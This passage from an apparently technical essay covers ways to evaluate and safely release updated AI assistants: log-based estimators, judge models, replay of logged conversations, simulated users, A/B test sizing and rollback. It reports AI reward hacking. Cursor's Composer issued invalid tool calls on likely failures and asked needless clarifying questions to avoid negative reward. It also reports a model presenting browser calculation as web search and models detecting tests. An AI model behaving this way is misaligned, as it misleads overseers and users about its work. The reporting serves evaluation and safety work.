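Smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but it added no information about the replies the new policies would write. For policies that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were typical of what the new policy would write. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log when this share is below 70%. Recomputed token probabilities also distorted the weights, so even a copy of the old policy, whose weights should all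 be 1, had an effective sample size of only 26% of the log.

One method had each policy write new replies and a cheap judge model score them. It ordered 94.4% of the policy pairs correctly. Adding the log through a doubly robust estimator did not improve accuracy, which was 94.1%. But confidence intervals based on raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 runs, so Landesberg and Narayan fitted a curve that converts each score into the average GPT-5 grade of replies with that score. The curve overrated a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31, an error they found by having GPT-5 grade a small sample of that policy's replies.

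For free text, the most useful part of the log may be its histories rather than its ratings. But the benchmark shows only that a cheap judge can predict an expensive judge's verdicts, not that either can predict users' judgments.

### Replaying logged conversations

Having a new model reply to logged conversations also reveals problems that an average score would hide. Williams and colleagues tested how well these replies predict a model's behaviour after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. Automatic graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. Once the model was released, the same graders counted them again in live traffic.

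When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, replay was correct for 84% of changes this large. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the predicted rates.

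For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than the much simpler forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues had fixed their predictions before looking at the live data, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Replay was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, made up of 8 of the 11 that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more and 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know beforehand which categories will change, so a predicted jump is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a forecast.

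The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. However, auditing replays would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the test software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are the hardest part to copy, because a web search or a file may have changed since the conversation. In a test on coding sessions, another model supplied the tool results, using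 the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of earlier results. The replays were almost impossible to tell from real sessions.

The old model's influence also persists in a replay. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models judged whether conversations looked like tests. Their answers depended on which company's model had written the assistant's side, even after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. This is less of a concern for a developer who replays conversations from an earlier model in the same family. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional evaluations.

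Some requests never reach the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives two examples: work that users did not submit because the old system was slow, and difficult requests that went to another team. If the new assistant is better, people may start bringing it these requests. Rare failures are also missing from the log, and OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

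A replay also lacks the user's next message, which matters most to a developer who wants to raise approval. A judge can check that "Which column holds the dates?" is clear and relevant, but not whether this user would have answered it. Williams and colleagues predicted misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in a single reply, so their results are not evidence that replay predicts approval. The closest evidence is the 0.95 correlation Meta found between reward-model scores on fixed prompts and hearts in live tests.

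### Simulated users

A simulated user can supply the missing message, but it imitates real users imperfectly. When Zhou and colleagues had people and language models play the same customers, the assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Of the people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Instructing one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but others less so, and its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

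Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, and the simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. A developer therefore can't confirm a two-point gain from a single simulated success rate.

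A simulator may still compare two policies correctly if its error is similar for both. The best evidence is from *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), which tested four versions of a support agent on simulated customers. The Brazilian bank Nubank had already used all four versions, and the paper compared the simulated failure rates with those in real conversations. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator it used. The correlation was 0.74. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. With only four versions, a random order would match the real one at least that well one time in six. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model, ranked the best version last.

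The simulated customers were not very lifelike. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. They were still useful for finding faults. Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 configurations of the agent, mostly with freely available models, in over 16,000 simulated conversations. The most promising one had a 35.2% failure rate in looking up information, compared with 2.4% for the existing agent. They reduced this rate by changing the prompt before any customer saw the new version.

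In the live test that followed, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no detectable change in satisfaction. An earlier live test had shown a gain of 36.7 points on a satisfaction scale from −100 to 100. But that test compared the new agent with a predecessor that handled a narrower range of requests, so the gain can't all be attributed to simulation. Nubank ran live tests only on candidates that had passed the screening, so it is unknown whether the rejected ones would have done worse with real customers.

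Simulation should work best where the user's part is simple, because answering a factual question is much easier to imitate than losing patience. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about missing details before generating an image. The simulated user had a full description of the image and only had to answer questions about it. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

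### A small live test

Only an A/B test with real users can settle whether they prefer the new assistant to the old one. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of ratings needed per version is then about

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average approval rate and d the difference to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. To tell 62% from 64%, a developer needs 16 × 0.63 × 0.37 / 0.02², or about 9,300 conversations per version. A difference of four points, as between answering at once and asking first in the spreadsheet example, takes about 2,300.

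These figures assume that every conversation yields a rating and that ratings are independent. If 1% of users leave a rating, 9,300 ratings require 930,000 conversations per version. If each user has 20 rated conversations with a correlation of 0.3, and always gets the same version, the required number of ratings rises from 9,300 to about 62,000. A small test can therefore catch a bad release but is often too small to confirm a modest improvement. If a serious harm never appears in a test of 9,300 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,100.

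The test also needs a measure that training did not optimise. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update lacked one. For the spreadsheet assistant, the developer could compare how often experts find that each policy's formulas solve the problem.

### Randomizing on purpose

A developer can learn more from the same exposure by randomizing strategies within one assistant. Suppose experts consider answering at once and asking first acceptable for spreadsheet requests, but consider coaching unacceptable. For the next 5,404 requests, the program chooses between the two acceptable strategies with equal probability in 20% of cases and lets the old assistant decide in the rest. The number of clarifying questions rises from 400 to about 860. If the average ratings stayed the same, that would be well above the roughly 530 needed for the pessimistic rule from the first section to choose asking first.

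The risk is small. If asking first lowered the thumbs-up rate by 0.05, the 460 additional questions would lead to about 23 fewer thumbs-up.

The randomized conversations are also the most useful data in the next log. Their propensity is exactly 0.5 regardless of the software that computes it, and the choice of policy doesn't depend on the user, so it isn't confounded. If the developer randomizes only one turn per conversation, the importance weights don't multiply across turns. Jin and Syrgkanis showed that even a small randomized sample can anchor what a developer learns from a much larger log.

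This is live exploration, but only among behaviours somebody has approved. It can't show how users would react to coaching. To find that out, the developer would first need to have experts review coaching replies and then run a separate, smaller trial.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor continuously trains its coding model Composer on live user reactions, in cycles of about five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that each cycle uses billions of tokens of interactions, and that Cursor releases a new version only if a set of tests shows no significant loss of quality.

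This speed keeps training almost entirely *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from its own replies rather than an older version's. Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward is noisy and needs large batches even with on-policy data. Off-policy data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also prefer real users because people are much harder to simulate than the computer the code runs on.

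The live comparison found that replies arrived 10.3% faster, in addition to the small improvements in lasting edits and dissatisfied messages (see the first section). It's hard to judge how certain those small improvements are without sample sizes or confidence intervals, but the samples were probably large given the scale of the service.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. One involved tool calls, which the model has to issue in a fixed format to edit a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

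In the other, subtler exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so code it didn't write could not lower its reward. Some of the questions were useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

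The same expected-reward calculation explains both exploits. Suppose a good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an edit has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call or a question earns 0. A developer training offline creates the same incentive to avoid edits by deleting failed conversations or counting missing reactions as neutral. An uncertainty penalty would probably not remove this incentive, because most logs contain enough clarifying questions that the penalty for asking one would be small.

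Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to sustain, because users who want to get work done will react badly to it. That is plausible for code, where a bad edit soon causes trouble, but less convincing for advice, because people tend to rate flattery highly.

Each version must pass a set of tests that includes CursorBench, a collection of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Developers can also use logged sessions to build tests like these, without needing propensities or ratings.

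### What fresh data adds

The theoretical case for learning on-policy is strong. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns from comparisons between pairs of replies. In each round, the current model writes the replies, someone compares them, and training on the comparisons produces the next model. If the batch is large enough, the next model is closer to the best one, so it writes more replies like the best model's, and the next batch is more informative.

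Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the best one, and let ε be the error one is willing to accept in the model's parameters. Leaving out constants, the number of comparisons needed is

offline, in the worst case: at least C / ε²

on-policy: C × ln(1/ε)

With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give 4 million comparisons offline and 30,000 on-policy. The on-policy formula can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, since noisy comparisons limit any method to an error of about 1/√n. Fresh data reduces the number of comparisons mainly by removing the factor C, so it helps much less if the log already covers the best policy well.

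The offline bound applies to every method that learns from comparisons of the starting model's replies, including pessimistic ones, so more caution cannot close this gap. Pessimism makes a bad release less likely, but it doesn't supply information that is missing from the log.

A better log can close much of the gap, at least in theory. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampling plan for choosing in advance which replies to compare, so that the comparisons cover every relevant feature. The data requirement then no longer depends on C, and two rounds are enough. This favours deliberate randomization over continuous training, but the replies are chosen because they are informative, and some may be replies that no user should see. The results also assume that people's preferences depend on a known list of features in a simple way.

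In an arithmetic test by Li and colleagues, training on the original model's replies achieved at best about 62% of the gain from training on fresh replies. A program could check every answer in that test, so training on a log of user ratings would probably achieve less.

The data can also be somewhat old. Sakhi and colleagues trained stably on answers from versions up to 256 training steps old. *Semi-online* training falls between using a fixed log and running a five-hour cycle. A developer collects a batch of conversations, trains on it, releases the result and repeats. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, tried this with small models that played two text games without knowing the rules. After each round, the model wrote down lessons from its recorded games and was then trained to play as if it could read those lessons while playing.

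The success rate rose with each round, and by the third, replies in one game were about 70% of their original length. Training the model on its own games rather than another model's made a difference. These results are encouraging for a developer who releases a new version every few weeks, but a game responds to every move, its feedback is never flattery, and a bad move harms no one.

### When to release and when to go back

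The developer should write down the criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to find a reason to release a candidate that took weeks to train. For each round of simulation, Alcobaça and colleagues state in advance what a change should improve and what result would qualify it for a live test.

For the spreadsheet assistant, the developer might reasonably start by releasing the candidate to 1% of users if it passes the coverage check, its estimated value after the uncertainty penalty is no lower than the old assistant's, and reviewers find no new kind of harmful reply in the replays. Free text will often fail the coverage check. The developer then has to rely on replays, judges and experts, and should start with fewer than 1% of users.

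Developers can use replay forecasts to set alarm thresholds. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases of some kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, and the first stage produces 200,000 replies. The expected count is 20, or 30 if the forecast is too low by the usual factor of 1.5. If the developer withdraws the candidate at 50 cases, ordinary forecasting errors will almost never trigger the alarm, while a fivefold increase almost always will. The counts are comparable only if the same graders are used before and after release.

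Approval needs a different rule because it fluctuates. A developer who checks an A/B test five times and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level will see a false difference about 14% of the time. It is better to fix the number of conversations in advance and stop early only for harm. Expert audits are slower but more reliable. With 400 audited replies per version, they can detect a drop of roughly 7 percentage points in solved problems, so they protect against serious damage but not against a gradual decline.

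Developers need to be able to revert to the old assistant quickly, but restoring an earlier version can take a day, as it did with GPT-4o. A developer who keeps the old assistant running for a few per cent of users can move everyone else back to it at once. The developer can also compare the two groups over time to detect effects that appear only after weeks, such as users who stop coming back.

A rollback leaves the failed version's conversations in the log, so that version's faults will look well covered in the next round of training. The developer has to record which version wrote each reply and why that version was withdrawn, and use audited outcomes instead of users' ratings as the reward for the failed version's conversations.
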